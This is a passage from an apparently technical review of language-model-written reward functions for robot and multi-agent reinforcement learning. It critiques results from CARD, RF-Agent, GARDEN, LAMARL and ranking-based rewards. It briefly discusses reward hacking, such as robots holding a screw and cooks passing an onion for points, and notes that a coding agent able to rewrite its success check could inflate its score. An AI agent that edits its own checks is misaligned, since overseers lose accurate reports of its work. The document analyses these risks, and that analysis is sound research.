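Suppose a screw-fitting robot has four stored attempts. A candidate reward function gives 0.5 for each step on which the robot holds the screw and 3 for fitting it. After the test, the language model raises the reward for fitting the screw from 3 to 20. The formal definition also discounts later rewards, but the table omits this discounting.

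| Attempt | Steps | Steps holding the screw | Average, fitting pays 3 | Average, fitting pays 20 | Total, fitting pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fits the screw | 40 | 20 | 0.325 | 0.75 | 30 |
| B: fits the screw | 20 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 25 |
| C: holds the screw until time runs out | 100 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 45 |
| D: never picks it up | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first reward, both successful attempts earn less per step than attempt C. Only two of the four success-failure pairs are in the right order, so this reward fails the test. With the revised reward, all four pairs are in the right order, and CARD would then train a policy.

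But the last column shows a weakness in the test. The learning algorithm maximises the total reward, not the average, and the revised reward still gives 45 for holding the screw until time runs out and at most 30 for fitting it. Discounting at γ = 0.99 doesn't change the ranking if the robot holds the screw at the end of each attempt, since attempt C then totals about 27, and A and B about 21 each. The robot could therefore learn to hold the screw instead of fitting it. CARD would detect the low success rate after training, but by then it would have used the time the test was meant to save.

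The appendix contains a failure on a task where a robot arm must lift a cube. After the first revision, a successful attempt of 104 steps received an average reward of −1.64 per step, while a failed attempt of 200 steps received −0.17. The program penalised distance and large movements on every step, and its reward for lifting the cube was too small to offset these penalties. The model halved both penalties and raised the weight on lifting from 2 to 10. The averages rose to −0.82 and −0.08, but the failed attempt still scored higher. Sun and colleagues nevertheless print this program as CARD's reward for the task after two revisions. CARD stops after a fixed number of revisions, so the program it returns may not have passed the test.

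The test also needs at least one success and one failure to compare, so the Evaluator cannot use it until the robot has completed the task at least once.

### How Su and colleagues misread CARD

The simulator labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the Evaluator does the rest of the test by arithmetic. Sun and colleagues designed the Evaluator to work without further queries to the language model. Su and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the test uses "the LLM itself" to judge whether behaviour matches the objective.

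The mistake affects Su and colleagues' argument about safety, because they present CARD as an example of how a language model could check generated rewards. The preference test can't do this. If a robot delivers a package by throwing it and the simulator counts that as a success, the test treats the throw as something to reward.

Su and colleagues also use CARD to support their claim that language models can adjust objectives "on-the-fly" as agents learn. But CARD revises the reward only between training runs, so its results provide no evidence about how agents cope when the reward changes during training.

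### CARD's results

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 manipulation tasks, six each from the Meta-World and ManiSkill2 benchmarks, with two revisions and five training runs per task. CARD's rewards were at least comparable to expert-written ones on 10 of the 12 tasks, and better on three of those. CARD also matched or outperformed Text2Reward and Eureka on every task, and it used the language model far less than Eureka did.

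Sun and colleagues compared one, two and three revisions on nine tasks and found that more revision did not always help. On seven tasks, the second revision gave the best result or one close to it. The third brought a clear improvement only on harder tasks, such as unlocking a door and sweeping a puck into a hole. Performance fell considerably after the third revision when the robot had to press a handle sideways or turn a tap. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model may introduce unwanted changes when asked to improve a reward that already works well.

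CARD's design makes such a decline possible. According to the published pseudocode, CARD returns the latest program without comparing it with earlier ones. Eureka replaces its best program only when a new one scores higher on the task reward. CARD could use a similar rule because it already records success rates during training, but it would then also have to train a policy on the final program.

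### Searching more widely

Eureka builds each round on a single program and discards the others, including weak ones that another revision might have made good. RF-Agent, by Gao and colleagues, keeps every program in a tree. Each node holds a reward program and its training results, and each branch is a series of revisions. RF-Agent chooses which program to revise next based on how well the program and its descendants have scored and how often the search has visited it. It also uses the language model's estimate of how likely the program is to produce expert behaviour, because early programs often score close to zero and are otherwise hard to tell apart.

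The model can then change the reward's structure, adjust the weights of its terms, or borrow parts from successful programs elsewhere in the tree. It can also review the revisions that led to the current program, or write a new one designed to differ from the rest.

On the seven Isaac tasks, with 80 programs per method, RF-Agent averaged a normalised score of 2.68 with GPT-4o, compared with Eureka's 2.00. Without the cabinet task, the scores were closer, at about 1.34 and 1.19. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the gap was wider, at 1.70 to 0.63, so a better search may partly compensate for a weaker model. RF-Agent also outperformed Eureka on most of ten harder two-handed tasks, with up to 512 programs per method. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent still requires repeated training.

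More elaborate searches may not be the best use of that training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that compares methods using the same kinds of feedback and the same amount of policy training. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI for the physical world, reports that BIRD implements 14 methods and reruns six published ones. A combination of a few simple design choices significantly outperformed the earlier methods in the comparison. Some reported improvements from new methods may therefore come from differences in budget or implementation.

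### Splitting the task into stages

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, ask the model for a measure of progress instead of a complete reward. The model divides the task into stages, such as moving to an object and grasping it. It then writes one function that identifies the current stage and another, Φ, that measures overall progress. The reward is

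γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + bonus for success

This is potential-based shaping with a potential written by a language model, so it rules out the screw loop even if the potential is poor. However, the guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, and the formula does not set it to zero there.

On two long tasks, including lifting a peg upright, this method nearly always succeeded, while the others succeeded less than 15% of the time. The reward may not explain the whole difference, because Zhang and colleagues also gave the robot an encoded description of its current stage, which a policy trained on the reward alone would not have. The program identifies the stage only from the current state, so it cannot handle tasks that need memory, such as the junction rule.

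Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, also divide tasks into stages, but they address a different weakness in Eureka, whose numerical report can't show whether a robot pushed a package to the target or threw it there. In their method, GPT-5 watches videos of the trained robot, scores each stage from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. The scores determine which reward program is kept, and the explanations guide the next revision. Here a language model does judge trajectories, as Su and colleagues imagined CARD doing, but the robot still learns from the reward program.

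Lee and colleagues compared this method with Eureka using the same model and amount of computing. On four long humanoid tasks, the two methods had comparable success rates, but Eureka's robot threw the package when told to push it. GPT-4.1 rated videos of the robots on how well they followed the instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports scores of 0.47 for Eureka and 0.70 for the new method. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since one language model used videos to select its rewards and another used videos to judge the results. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks, both methods followed the instructions well.

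### Agents that inspect the code

In Eureka, a script decides which parts of the simulator the language model can see. Coding agents, which are language models that can open files and run programs, can inspect the simulator themselves. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026) tests this with agents that write planning programs for robots rather than rewards. In the standard condition, the agents could reset and run the simulator but not read its code. In another, agents using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra could read the source, reuse its functions and set the simulator to any state. A reward-writing agent with this access could check that a variable exists before using it, or place a screw in the hole to see what value its reward returns.

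*Hyperagents* (2026) describes an agent that revises its own instructions for writing rewards. One of its additions was a warning in capital letters not to use two variables that do not exist in the simulator. Individual programs had made this error, and the warning applied to all later ones.

Coding agents can also take over more of the training process. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes systems that organise experiments and revise the learning process as well as the reward. It warns that keeping decisions separate from the measurement of their results matters more as agents edit more of the system. An agent that could rewrite the success check could raise its score without improving the robot. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents build the success check for real robots and the procedure for resetting the scene. People assess this code and the agents correct it before the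 agents start improving the robot's policy on their own.

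## Searching for rewards that make a team cooperate

The reward programs for single robots return one number at each step, while a program for a team can return a separate number for every agent. This helps with credit assignment, because the language model can reward the agent that did something useful without rewarding its teammates. But separate rewards can make the agents compete with each other, which a shared reward does not do.

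### One reward for each agent

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, add the program's output to the task reward. At step t, agent i receives

training reward for agent i = task reward + λrᵢ

The task reward is the same for everyone, rᵢ is the program's value for agent i, and λ is a fixed weight. In Overcooked, for example, both cooks receive 20 points whenever the team delivers a soup. A language model might add these bonuses:

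```
def reward(cooks):
    values = []
    for cook in cooks:
        value = 0
        if cook.passed_ingredient: value += 1
        if cook.filled_pot:        value += 1
        values.append(value)
    return values
```

A cook who passes an onion across the counter now gets credit immediately, even if the partner never turns it into soup. If the program rewarded only filling the pot, both cooks would have a reason to crowd around it.

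The program above has the same flaw as the screw bonus, since the cooks could earn reward by passing the same onion back and forth for a whole episode. Lu and colleagues proved that giving each agent its own potential does not change the game's equilibria, but Urgun and Gungor do not restrict the language model to potential-based rewards. They rely on testing the trained team instead.

### The incentive-aware search

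The search works as follows:

1. The language model receives a description of the task, the quantities the simulator can report, the required form of the program and summaries of earlier attempts. It writes four reward programs.
2. Software checks each program before any training.
3. MAPPO trains a new team from scratch on each valid program, with the same settings and 21 training iterations every time.
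4. The software scores each team by the task reward alone.
5. It also calculates three diagnostics and stores them with the program and its score. The next generation of programs draws on this archive.

Urgun and Gungor ran two generations, so each search tested up to eight programs. The search returns the one with the highest task score.

The checks in step 2 require a program to accept the right inputs and return one value per agent. The same inputs must always produce the same values, and the program must still run if the simulator does not provide a quantity. The software also clips the values to a fixed range. If a program crashes, the language model receives the error message and has a limited number of attempts to fix the program.

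These checks catch broken code but do not test whether a reward makes sense, so the onion program could pass them all. Clipping limits the reward for each step but not the total for an episode, so small bonuses can still add up to more than the reward for a soup.

Scoring a program by the task reward catches this kind of fault, but only after the search has trained a team with it. Two cooks who pass one onion back and forth earn a high shaping reward but deliver no soup, so the program that rewarded them scores zero. If the search ranked programs by the total reward they produced, it might choose this one.

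### Three diagnostics

A low score doesn't show why a team failed, so Urgun and Gungor also give the language model three other measures. These can influence the programs it writes next, but not which program wins.

**Payoff imbalance** measures how unevenly the program distributes the shaping reward. For each agent, let Sᵢ be the discounted sum of its shaping rewards over an episode. For n agents,

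Δ = Σᵢ<ⱼ |Sᵢ − Sⱼ| / [(n − 1) Σᵢ |Sᵢ| + ε]

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For two agents, this is almost exactly

Δ = |S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|)

If one cook collects 12 points and the other 4, the imbalance is 8/16 = 0.5. Equal totals give 0, and totals of 16 and 0 give 1. Totals with opposite signs, such as 6 and −1, also give 1 (7/7), even if the negative total is close to zero.

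**Incentive alignment** measures whether the agents receive their shaping rewards at the same moments. It is the correlation between their rewards across the steps of an episode, averaged over all pairs of agents:

ρ = average over pairs of corr(rᵢ, rⱼ)

A correlation near 1 means the rewards rise and fall together. Urgun and Gungor interpret values near zero or below as a possible sign of conflicting incentives, but a successful handover can also produce such values. Suppose in a ten-step episode one cook receives 1 point for putting down an onion at step 3, and the other receives 1 point for collecting it at step 6. The correlation is −0.01/0.09 ≈ −0.11, even though the cooks were rewarded for two halves of the same handover.

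**Action coupling** measures how far one agent's actions depend on the other's. For two agents,

NMI = I(A₁; A₂) / √[H(A₁)H(A₂)]

H is the entropy of an agent's actions, or how unpredictable they are. I is the mutual information, or how much knowing one agent's action reduces the uncertainty about the other's. If both cooks choose left or right at random and independently, the coupling is 0. If they choose at random but always match, it is 1. Two cooks who step from side to side in unison would score 1 without cooking anything.

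Action coupling rose from one generation to the next in all four kitchens that Urgun and Gungor tested, and incentive alignment rose in three. In the fourth, Forced Coordination, the main change was a large drop in payoff imbalance. Forced Coordination depends on repeated handovers, so the ten-step example may explain why alignment was less informative there. Urgun and Gungor did not run the search without the diagnostics, so the second generation may have improved simply because the language model could see the earlier programs and their scores.

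### Results in four kitchens

Each episode lasts 200 steps. The table gives the average task return of the best team in each generation.

| Layout | Main difficulty | Task reward only | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Little space to move | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | Cooks must hand items to each other | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | Cooks can block a circular corridor | 13 | 102 | 153 |
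| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook has better access to different stations | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The improvement was largest in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, where cooks trained on the task reward alone rarely delivered a soup. In Coordination Ring, these cooks also averaged 11.3 invalid deliveries per episode, compared with 0.85 in the second generation.

The delivery count for the Coordination Ring baseline appears to be a misprint. Each soup is worth 20 points, and every other return in the paper's results equals 20 times the average number of deliveries. Urgun and Gungor list 0.15 deliveries for this baseline, which would give a return of 3 instead of the reported 13. The correct count is probably 0.65, which gives 13 and also fits their statement that deliveries rose nearly 12-fold, to 7.65.

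The baseline teams received no shaping reward, so the results show that generated shaping can be much better than none, but not that it beats shaping written by an expert. Overcooked has built-in bonuses for steps such as filling a pot, and a baseline trained with them would have been a harder test.

Luck in training could also account for some of the search's gains. Urgun and Gungor report how much results vary between evaluation episodes, but not between repeated training runs. If four equally good programs differed only by luck in training, the best would on average score about one standard deviation above their mean. Luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 to 153, but it could explain the rise from 180 to 188 in Cramped Room.

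### Comparing generated and expert rewards

Wei, Yi and colleagues (2025) include the comparison with experts in their study of truck platooning, *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model*. Trucks save fuel by driving close behind one another, but they may have to wait or change speed to form a group. The researchers simulated 100 trucks on a road network linking 41 cities in China's Yangtze River Delta. They used QMIX, which learns one value for the whole team, and defined the reward as a single number instead of one per truck.

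In the PCRD method, GPT-4o first answers questions about the simulator's code and then writes four programs. Over four rounds of revision, it adds a component to the best program, simplifies it, changes its weights or tries a different idea. When GPT-4o answered the questions first, 99% of 600 generated programs ran without errors, compared with 91% when it did not.

Wei and colleagues also changed how the search selects a program, because a team's performance can peak briefly during training and then collapse. They measure the objective 100 times during training. A program stays in the search only if its results improve between the early and late stages, follow an upward trend and fluctuate less than half as much at the end as at the start. The search then selects the remaining program with the highest peak.

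They tested three ways of coordinating the trucks, each with two objectives: the fuel profit from platooning, and the share of the total distance driven in platoons minus the relative delay. The expert rewards came from researchers who had also designed the tasks, including Wei and colleagues in an earlier study. The percentages below compare each generated reward's best result with the expert reward's best result.

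| Objective | What trucks control | Eureka | PCRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel profit | Waiting time | −5.7% | +13.0% |
| Fuel profit | Speed | −3.9% | −3.3% |
| Fuel profit | Both | −10.0% | +7.1% |
| Platooning minus delay | Waiting time | +17.3% | +17.4% |
| Platooning minus delay | Speed | +1.2% | +14.6% |
| Platooning minus delay | Both | +9.3% | +21.0% |

PCRD beat the expert reward in five of the six cases, and its average improvement across all six was about 12%. Wei and colleagues report 10% because they divide some of the differences by PCRD's result instead of the expert's.

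Both searches did better against the experts when there were two objectives to balance. GPT-4o's instruction was to form as many platoons as possible "while reducing delay time", but it didn't specify how much delay to accept for one more platoon. The formula for the objective specified this trade-off, and the search used the formula to choose between programs. PCRD also tested about 20 programs for each case, whereas the expert reward did not come from a comparable search.

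A more elaborate search may bring little benefit when the task reward already gives frequent feedback. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) compared their method, ARBO, with five other searches, including Eureka and RF-Agent. ARBO uses a language-model agent that can consult the full record of earlier programs and training results before it writes new programs. In one test, on four road networks, a separate learner controlled the traffic signals at each intersection and received feedback on delays at every step. After 128 programs each, all six methods performed about equally, with ARBO's final result at 0.95 times the average of the others. On a power-grid task with much sparser feedback, ARBO's result was 2.9 times the others' average.

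### GARDEN: one reward for several scenarios

All these searches test a reward in the same setting it was designed for, so a new kitchen or a larger team may require another search. In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) instead developed one reward program on several related scenarios, then used it unchanged to train new teams on scenarios the language model had not seen. The agents' policies do not carry over, so the experiment tests only whether the reward transfers.

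Urgun ran one search for Overcooked and another for the combat simulator SMAX. Each had three development scenarios and two hidden ones. In Overcooked, the hidden kitchens were Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the cooks work around a central counter. In SMAX, the learning side had five to eight units in the development battles and ten in the hidden ones. One hidden battle was ten marines against eleven, and in the other, each side had ten units of random types in random positions.

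The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, worked as an agent that could read the code for the simulator and the learning algorithm, examine recorded episodes and write its own analysis scripts. It could test drafts in up to two full training runs per session. Each search had three generations of two independent sessions, producing six programs in total.

MAPPO then trained teams with each program on all three development scenarios. A fixed formula chose the winner:

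score = average of (J − J₀) / max(|J₀|, 1)

J is the task return with the generated program, and J₀ is the return with the simulator's built-in reward. If a program raises a kitchen's return from 100 to 130, that kitchen contributes 0.3. A combat win rate that rises from 0.2 to 0.5 also contributes 0.3, because the divisor is never less than 1. The language model plays no part in the choice.

In one kitchen used during development, the agent found that cooks trained with the built-in reward left the second pot empty throughout eight recorded episodes. A new program accounted for how much cooking was needed and shared some of the credit for production. The cooks then used both pots, and average deliveries rose from 9 to 12.

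The other example was a battle of five marines against six. The team trained on the first draft won 22 of 256 battles. After examining missed chances to fire, the agent removed the individual penalties for dying, kept a shared reward for preserving the team and revised several other terms. The next team won 238 of 256 battles. Individual penalties give each marine a reason to stay out of danger while others fight, so they may have caused the poor result. But the agent changed several terms at once, and Urgun used a single training seed.

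For the hidden scenarios, Urgun trained ten teams with each reward. The built-in reward includes hand-written shaping, so it was a stronger baseline than the task-only reward in the earlier study. The GARDEN reward raised the task return over this baseline by 58.2% in Forced Coordination and 52.5% in Counter Circuit.

In SMAX, Urgun also compared GARDEN with two simpler searches that had the same number of programs and trial runs but could not write their own analyses. One received a fixed set of diagnostics, and the other refined the best program using feedback similar to Eureka's.

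| Reward | 10 marines against 11 | 10 random units per side | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 27.3% | 74.6% | 51.0% |
| Fixed diagnostics | 91.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% |
| Eureka-inspired | 87.6% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 89.9% |

Most of the increase in the average came from the marine battle, where all three generated rewards beat the built-in one by at least 60 percentage points. Much of the benefit therefore did not depend on GARDEN's wider access to evidence. The differences were smaller in the battle with random units, where the Eureka-inspired reward did worse than the built-in one.

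Urgun ran each search only once. The ten training seeds show how much results vary between teams trained on the same program, but not how much they would vary between programs from repeated searches. GARDEN's lead of 5.7 points over fixed diagnostics could therefore be due partly to a lucky search. The searches also differed in their access to evidence, their use of earlier designs and the amount of work by the language model, with GARDEN making far more model calls. Because these factors varied together, it is not possible to tell which of them mattered.

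Another limitation of the comparison with built-in shaping is that Urgun kept the shaping's weight constant throughout training, as he did for the generated rewards, while the standard Overcooked configuration in the software he used reduces it over time. This could matter because the built-in bonuses for a three-ingredient soup total 17 points (3 for each ingredient put in a pot, 3 for a dish and 5 for collecting the soup), almost as much as the 20 for delivering it. The usual schedule lets the task reward dominate later in training and might have produced a stronger baseline.

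Urgun had also examined one of the hidden SMAX scenarios in pilot experiments before fixing the design. The language model was not given that scenario, but Urgun's choices were not completely independent of it.

### Rewards for teams of robots

Two studies trained policies with generated rewards and then tested them on physical robots. In Zhu, Zhou and colleagues' *LAMARL* (2025), a group of robots must fill a given shape, such as a letter, while spacing themselves evenly and avoiding collisions. Each robot sees only its surroundings. The language model writes a reward function that gives a robot 1 when it is inside the shape, is not colliding with its neighbours and has finished exploring the empty space nearby, and 0 otherwise.

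The language model also writes a simple controller, called a prior policy, which pulls robots towards the shape, pushes them away from their neighbours and synchronises their movement. During training, the algorithm adjusts each robot's policy to maximise

Q − α(a − a_prior)²

Q is the estimated value of the robot's action a, a_prior is the action the controller recommends, and α determines how strongly training keeps a close to a_prior.

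Zhu and colleagues tested 30 simulated robots on all 26 letter shapes. The robots trained with LAMARL covered an average of 58.4% of the cells in each shape. A carefully hand-designed controller covered 58.2%, and reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward covered 56.3%. These differences are small compared with the variation in coverage over time, which had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

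The robots trained on the hand-written reward did not have the prior policy, so the results do not show that the generated reward was better. When Zhu and colleagues removed the prior policy from LAMARL, training on the letter R took 1,360 episodes to converge instead of 720, and the unevenness of the final arrangement rose from 0.11 to 0.15. In the main comparison, the hand-written reward gave an unevenness of 0.13 for the same letter. The measurements are not exactly alike, but they suggest that LAMARL's advantage came mainly from the prior policy.

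Zhu and colleagues describe the prior policy as improving sample efficiency by 185.9%. They calculated this by dividing the number of episodes needed without the prior policy by the number needed with it, so training without it took about 1.86 times as many episodes, an improvement of about 86%.

In LAMARL, the language model reviews the functions it writes, although a person can do this instead. LAMARL does not search through rewards or revise them after training. In 200 attempts with OpenAI's o1-preview, 68.5% of the outputs had the same logic as a known working version. The share fell to 2.5% without the ready-made helper functions that Zhu and colleagues normally supply. An engineer with a new task would have no working version to compare against and might have to train the robots to find out whether the functions were right.

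Zhu and colleagues then had eight physical robots form several shapes using each method, and judged the results by eye. The robots trained with LAMARL formed the shapes evenly and without collisions, while those trained on the hand-written reward had trouble with complex shapes.

The second study used three robots that had to keep a triangular formation, avoid moving obstacles and reach a destination quickly. In *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance*, Yao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave all three robots the same reward, though each had its own policy. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the first reward and revised it between rounds of training, based on the success rate, near misses, formation error, time and average acceleration. Yao and colleagues left out the size of the reward because the model could raise it by increasing the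 coefficients.

The early revisions improved one objective at the expense of another:

| Round | Success rate | Time | Formation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easier setting) | 60% | 11.0 s | 74.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 10.9 s | 56.0 |
| 2 | 95% | 11.5 s | 73.8 |
| 3 | 100% | 11.7 s | 27.2 |

After round 1, the model strengthened the penalties for approaching obstacles. The success rate rose, but so did the formation error. It then gave more weight to the formation, and both results improved. Each row is an average over only 20 episodes.

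In a larger test of 900 episodes, robots trained with the generated reward succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 93% for an earlier human-designed reward and 79% for ORCA-F, a method that does not use a generated reward. The improvement over the human-designed reward was slight in success rate but clearer in time (11.5 seconds against 14.5) and formation error (26.7 against 37.4). However, the human-designed reward came from a study whose real-world tests had only a few static obstacles, while the language model revised its reward using results from the harder setting.

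The physical robots also avoided moving obstacles and kept their formation in a five-metre-square area, but Yao and colleagues report no success rate for this test. They warn that the language model may no longer account for the original requirements after several revisions.

### Selection still needs a task reward

Li and colleagues write the problem behind a reward search as

R* = arg max F(A(R))

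A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from reward R, and F is a fixed measure of how well that policy does the task. The language model can change R but not F. In Overcooked, F awards 20 points per soup, and in SMAX it counts the battles won. For the trucks, F is fuel profit or the balance between platooning and delay. In each case, a person defined F before the search began. Li and colleagues also run the evaluation outside the agent's workspace, so the agent cannot start an evaluation or edit its results.

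However, the search can favor better programs only if F scores them differently. If none of the first teams delivers a soup, their programs all score zero and F cannot rank them. The diagnostics may help the language model write better programs, but they do not change these scores.

Behaviour that F does not measure also has no effect on the score. For example, a team in which one cook does all the work scores the same as a team that shares it, if both deliver the same number of soups. In their single-robot study, Lee and colleagues measured the success rate separately from how well the behaviour matched the instruction.

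Yao and colleagues give the language model several measures instead of a single F and let it balance them. This is closer to stating an objective in words, but people still chose the measures and supplied the formula for formation error.

These searches are easiest to use where success is easy to count. For an instruction such as "help each other when stuck", a language model could write several rewards, but the search could not rank them without a measure of helping.

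## Language models that score behaviour and divide reward among agents

A language model might provide the missing measure of helping by reading a description of what the agents did and judging whether they helped each other. A fixed rule then turns this judgement into a reward or a cost, so the model writes no reward code.

### GPT-3 as the reward function

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed using a language model to score an agent's behaviour in *Reward Design with Language Models*, and tested the idea with GPT-3. Each prompt contained a description of the task, the user's objective, a text summary of the episode, and a question asking whether the agent had met the objective. A short hand-written program converted the answer into a reward of 1 or 0 for the agent. Users could state the objective as a phrase or give a few examples.

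In one test, Kwon and colleagues used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. They trained the second player for users with different preferences, such as rejecting any offer below 30%. Given ten labelled offers, GPT-3 judged new ones about as accurately as an ordinary classifier trained on the same ten. Given one labelled offer and a short explanation, GPT-3 remained accurate, while the classifier, which could not read the explanation, did much worse.

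The next test used four classic two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The user named a principle without giving examples, and GPT-3 had to pick the outcomes that satisfied it. The principles were total welfare, equality, Rawlsian fairness (making the lowest payoff as high as possible) and Pareto-optimality (no player can gain unless another loses). GPT-3 averaged 61% accuracy, compared with 19% when the prompt left out the principle. The trained agents chose a correct outcome 88% of the time. They could be more accurate than GPT-3 because several outcomes may satisfy a principle, and an agent needs to find only one. For most principles, accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the payoffs, so GPT-3 may have partly remembered these well-known games.

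In the longest task, an agent called Alice negotiated with a fixed partner over books, hats and balls. Users described a negotiating style with three labelled examples and explanations. GPT-3 labelled 90% of the negotiations correctly, and Alice then showed the right style 80% of the time. With a classifier trained on the same examples, these figures were 50% and 33%. Training Alice on the true rule for each style produced the right style 84% of the time, so GPT-3's mistakes had little effect on Alice's behaviour.

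But an accurate scorer can still train an agent poorly. For the "versatile" style, in which Alice never repeats a proposal, the classifier labelled 96% of negotiations as not versatile. It was about as accurate as GPT-3 because most of them were not. Because it almost never gave a reward, Alice learned the style much less well from it than from GPT-3.

Kwon and colleagues also asked ten people to choose a style themselves, and some chose styles such as "polite" or "considerate". On a scale from 1 to 5, the ten users gave an average of 3.7 to agents trained on their examples and 1.6 to agents trained on the same examples with the labels reversed. The study is small, but it tests training an agent on a quality that nobody has defined numerically, which a reward search cannot do.

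A judgment of a whole episode still arrives as late as the task reward, and if every agent receives it, it doesn't show which agent was responsible for the result.

### Ranking states from each agent's viewpoint

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, address both problems by asking the language model about single steps, separately for each agent. Their method works as follows:

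1. Software collects pairs of consecutive states from the environment.
2. For each agent, it describes the pair in words, labelling that agent "ego" and the others "teammate".
3. The language model judges whether the ego agent's action helped the team. If so, the later state ranks above the earlier one.
4. A neural network, the scoring model, learns from these rankings to give every state a score from that agent's viewpoint.
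5. During training, each agent receives the change in its own score at every step.

If oᵢ and o′ᵢ are agent i's views of the earlier and later states, and σᵢ is its score, the reward is

rᵢ = σᵢ(o′ᵢ) − σᵢ(oᵢ)

The separate viewpoints matter when agents do different things. Suppose two agents must each press a switch, and the green one steps towards its switch while the orange one wanders off. Whether the team's situation has improved has no clear answer, but a language model asked about each agent in turn can rank green's step as good and orange's as bad. Agents with the same job can share a scoring model because the labels already distinguish them.

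The prompt also tells the language model to assume that the teammate will do what is best for the team. Without this assumption, each agent might keep changing its choice of switch in response to the other's last move. The language model does all its ranking before training, so the agents don't have to wait for a query at every step.

### Why repeated rankings help

Language models sometimes rank a pair wrongly, and they may give different answers to the same question. Lin and colleagues therefore ask about each pair several times. Let d be the difference between the later state's score and the earlier one's. The scoring model treats the probability that the later state is better as

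P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Training moves P towards c, the share of the rankings that favour the later state. For a single pair, the best fit is therefore

d = ln[c / (1 − c)]

If the rankings split evenly, d is 0 and the agent receives no reward. If three out of four favour the later state, d is ln 3, or about 1.1. If all of them favour the later state, d in theory grows without limit, so suppose training stops when d reaches 3.

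Suppose green and orange have each taken a good step towards their own switches, and the language model always ranks green's step correctly.

| Rankings of orange's step | Green's reward | Orange's reward |
|---|---|---|
| One query, wrong | +3 | −3 |
| Four queries, one wrong | +3 | +1.1 |
| Four queries, two wrong | +3 | 0 |
| Four queries, all wrong | +3 | −3 |

With a single query, one wrong ranking gives orange the maximum penalty for a good step, whereas with four queries it only reduces orange's reward. If each ranking is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the reward has the wrong sign in 30% of cases with one query and about 8% with four. With four queries, the reward is zero in another 26% of cases.

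The last row shows that repetition cannot fix a mistake the language model makes every time because it misunderstands the task. The scoring model treats these consistent answers as certain.

The idea comes from an earlier study of single agents, *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which proved that the scores of two states converge as the rankings become less consistent. In small mazes with keys and locked doors, GPT-4 ranked at least 98% of pairs correctly, while Llama-3 8B ranked 54% to 69% correctly. The scoring models were usually more accurate than the rankings they learned from, presumably because they combined evidence from similar states. In another test, ten queries per pair were enough to train an almost optimal policy from rankings that were only 60% accurate. The researchers created these errors by flipping correct rankings at random, so extra queries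 could average them out, but a language model's own errors may be less random.

The reward resembles potential-based shaping, but the theorem that such shaping leaves equilibria unchanged doesn't fully cover it, because the formula leaves out the discount factor and an agent that stands still receives nothing even if its score changes. For example, if a teammate's move lowers a waiting agent's score from 2 to 1, the agent isn't penalised, but it earns 1 point when it moves and restores the score to 2. If this kept happening, the agent could collect points without making progress, much like the robots with the screw. Nothing in the published results suggests that agents learned to do this.

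### Switches, rubble and pistons

Lin and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In Two-Switch, two agents must trigger two switches to open a door, and at least one must then reach a target behind it. In Victim-Rubble, the green agent heals victims and the orange agent clears rubble, some of which blocks the way to a victim. In Pistonball, five pistons move up and down to roll a ball from right to left.

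The agents learned with independent PPO, in which each agent trains separately. The baselines were QMIX, VDN and MAPPO with the team reward. Every environment except Pistonball also had a MAPPO baseline with hand-written individual bonuses added. The researchers also trained scoring models on rankings from a hand-written rule. The table shows the results over three training runs, with one query per pair.

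| Source of the rankings | Two-Switch | Victim-Rubble | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Optimal | Optimal, slightly slower than GPT-4o | Optimal |
| GPT-4o | Optimal | Optimal | Useful, but slower to learn |
| Llama 3.1 70B, compressed | Slower to learn | Optimal | Optimal |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No useful policy | Optimal | Optimal |

The agents generally learned faster with these rewards than with the baselines. In Pistonball, the baselines did not succeed within the 18,000 training steps allowed, and GPT-4o did worse than the smaller models because it had trouble with the physics of the ball.

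With a second query, the compressed Llama model reached the optimal return in Two-Switch. The extra query made little difference in Pistonball, where one was already enough. In a test with artificial errors, four queries at 80% accuracy were also enough to reach the optimal return in Two-Switch. At 70% accuracy, a single query failed in Two-Switch, but four queries produced some useful policies.

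Lin and colleagues say their method outperforms dense, hand-written rewards for individual agents, but the bonuses they compared it with were sparse. For example, an agent received 1 point for triggering a switch and nothing for approaching it. The hand-written ranking rule is a fairer comparison because it also gives feedback at every step. It did about as well as GPT-4o overall, so much of the improvement probably came from frequent individual feedback, which the language model provided without anyone having to write a rule.

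The time limit also favoured the new method. QMIX and VDN began to learn much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, but the comparison had ended by then. Fast learning is still valuable, but the experiment doesn't show that QMIX and VDN would have produced worse teams with more training.

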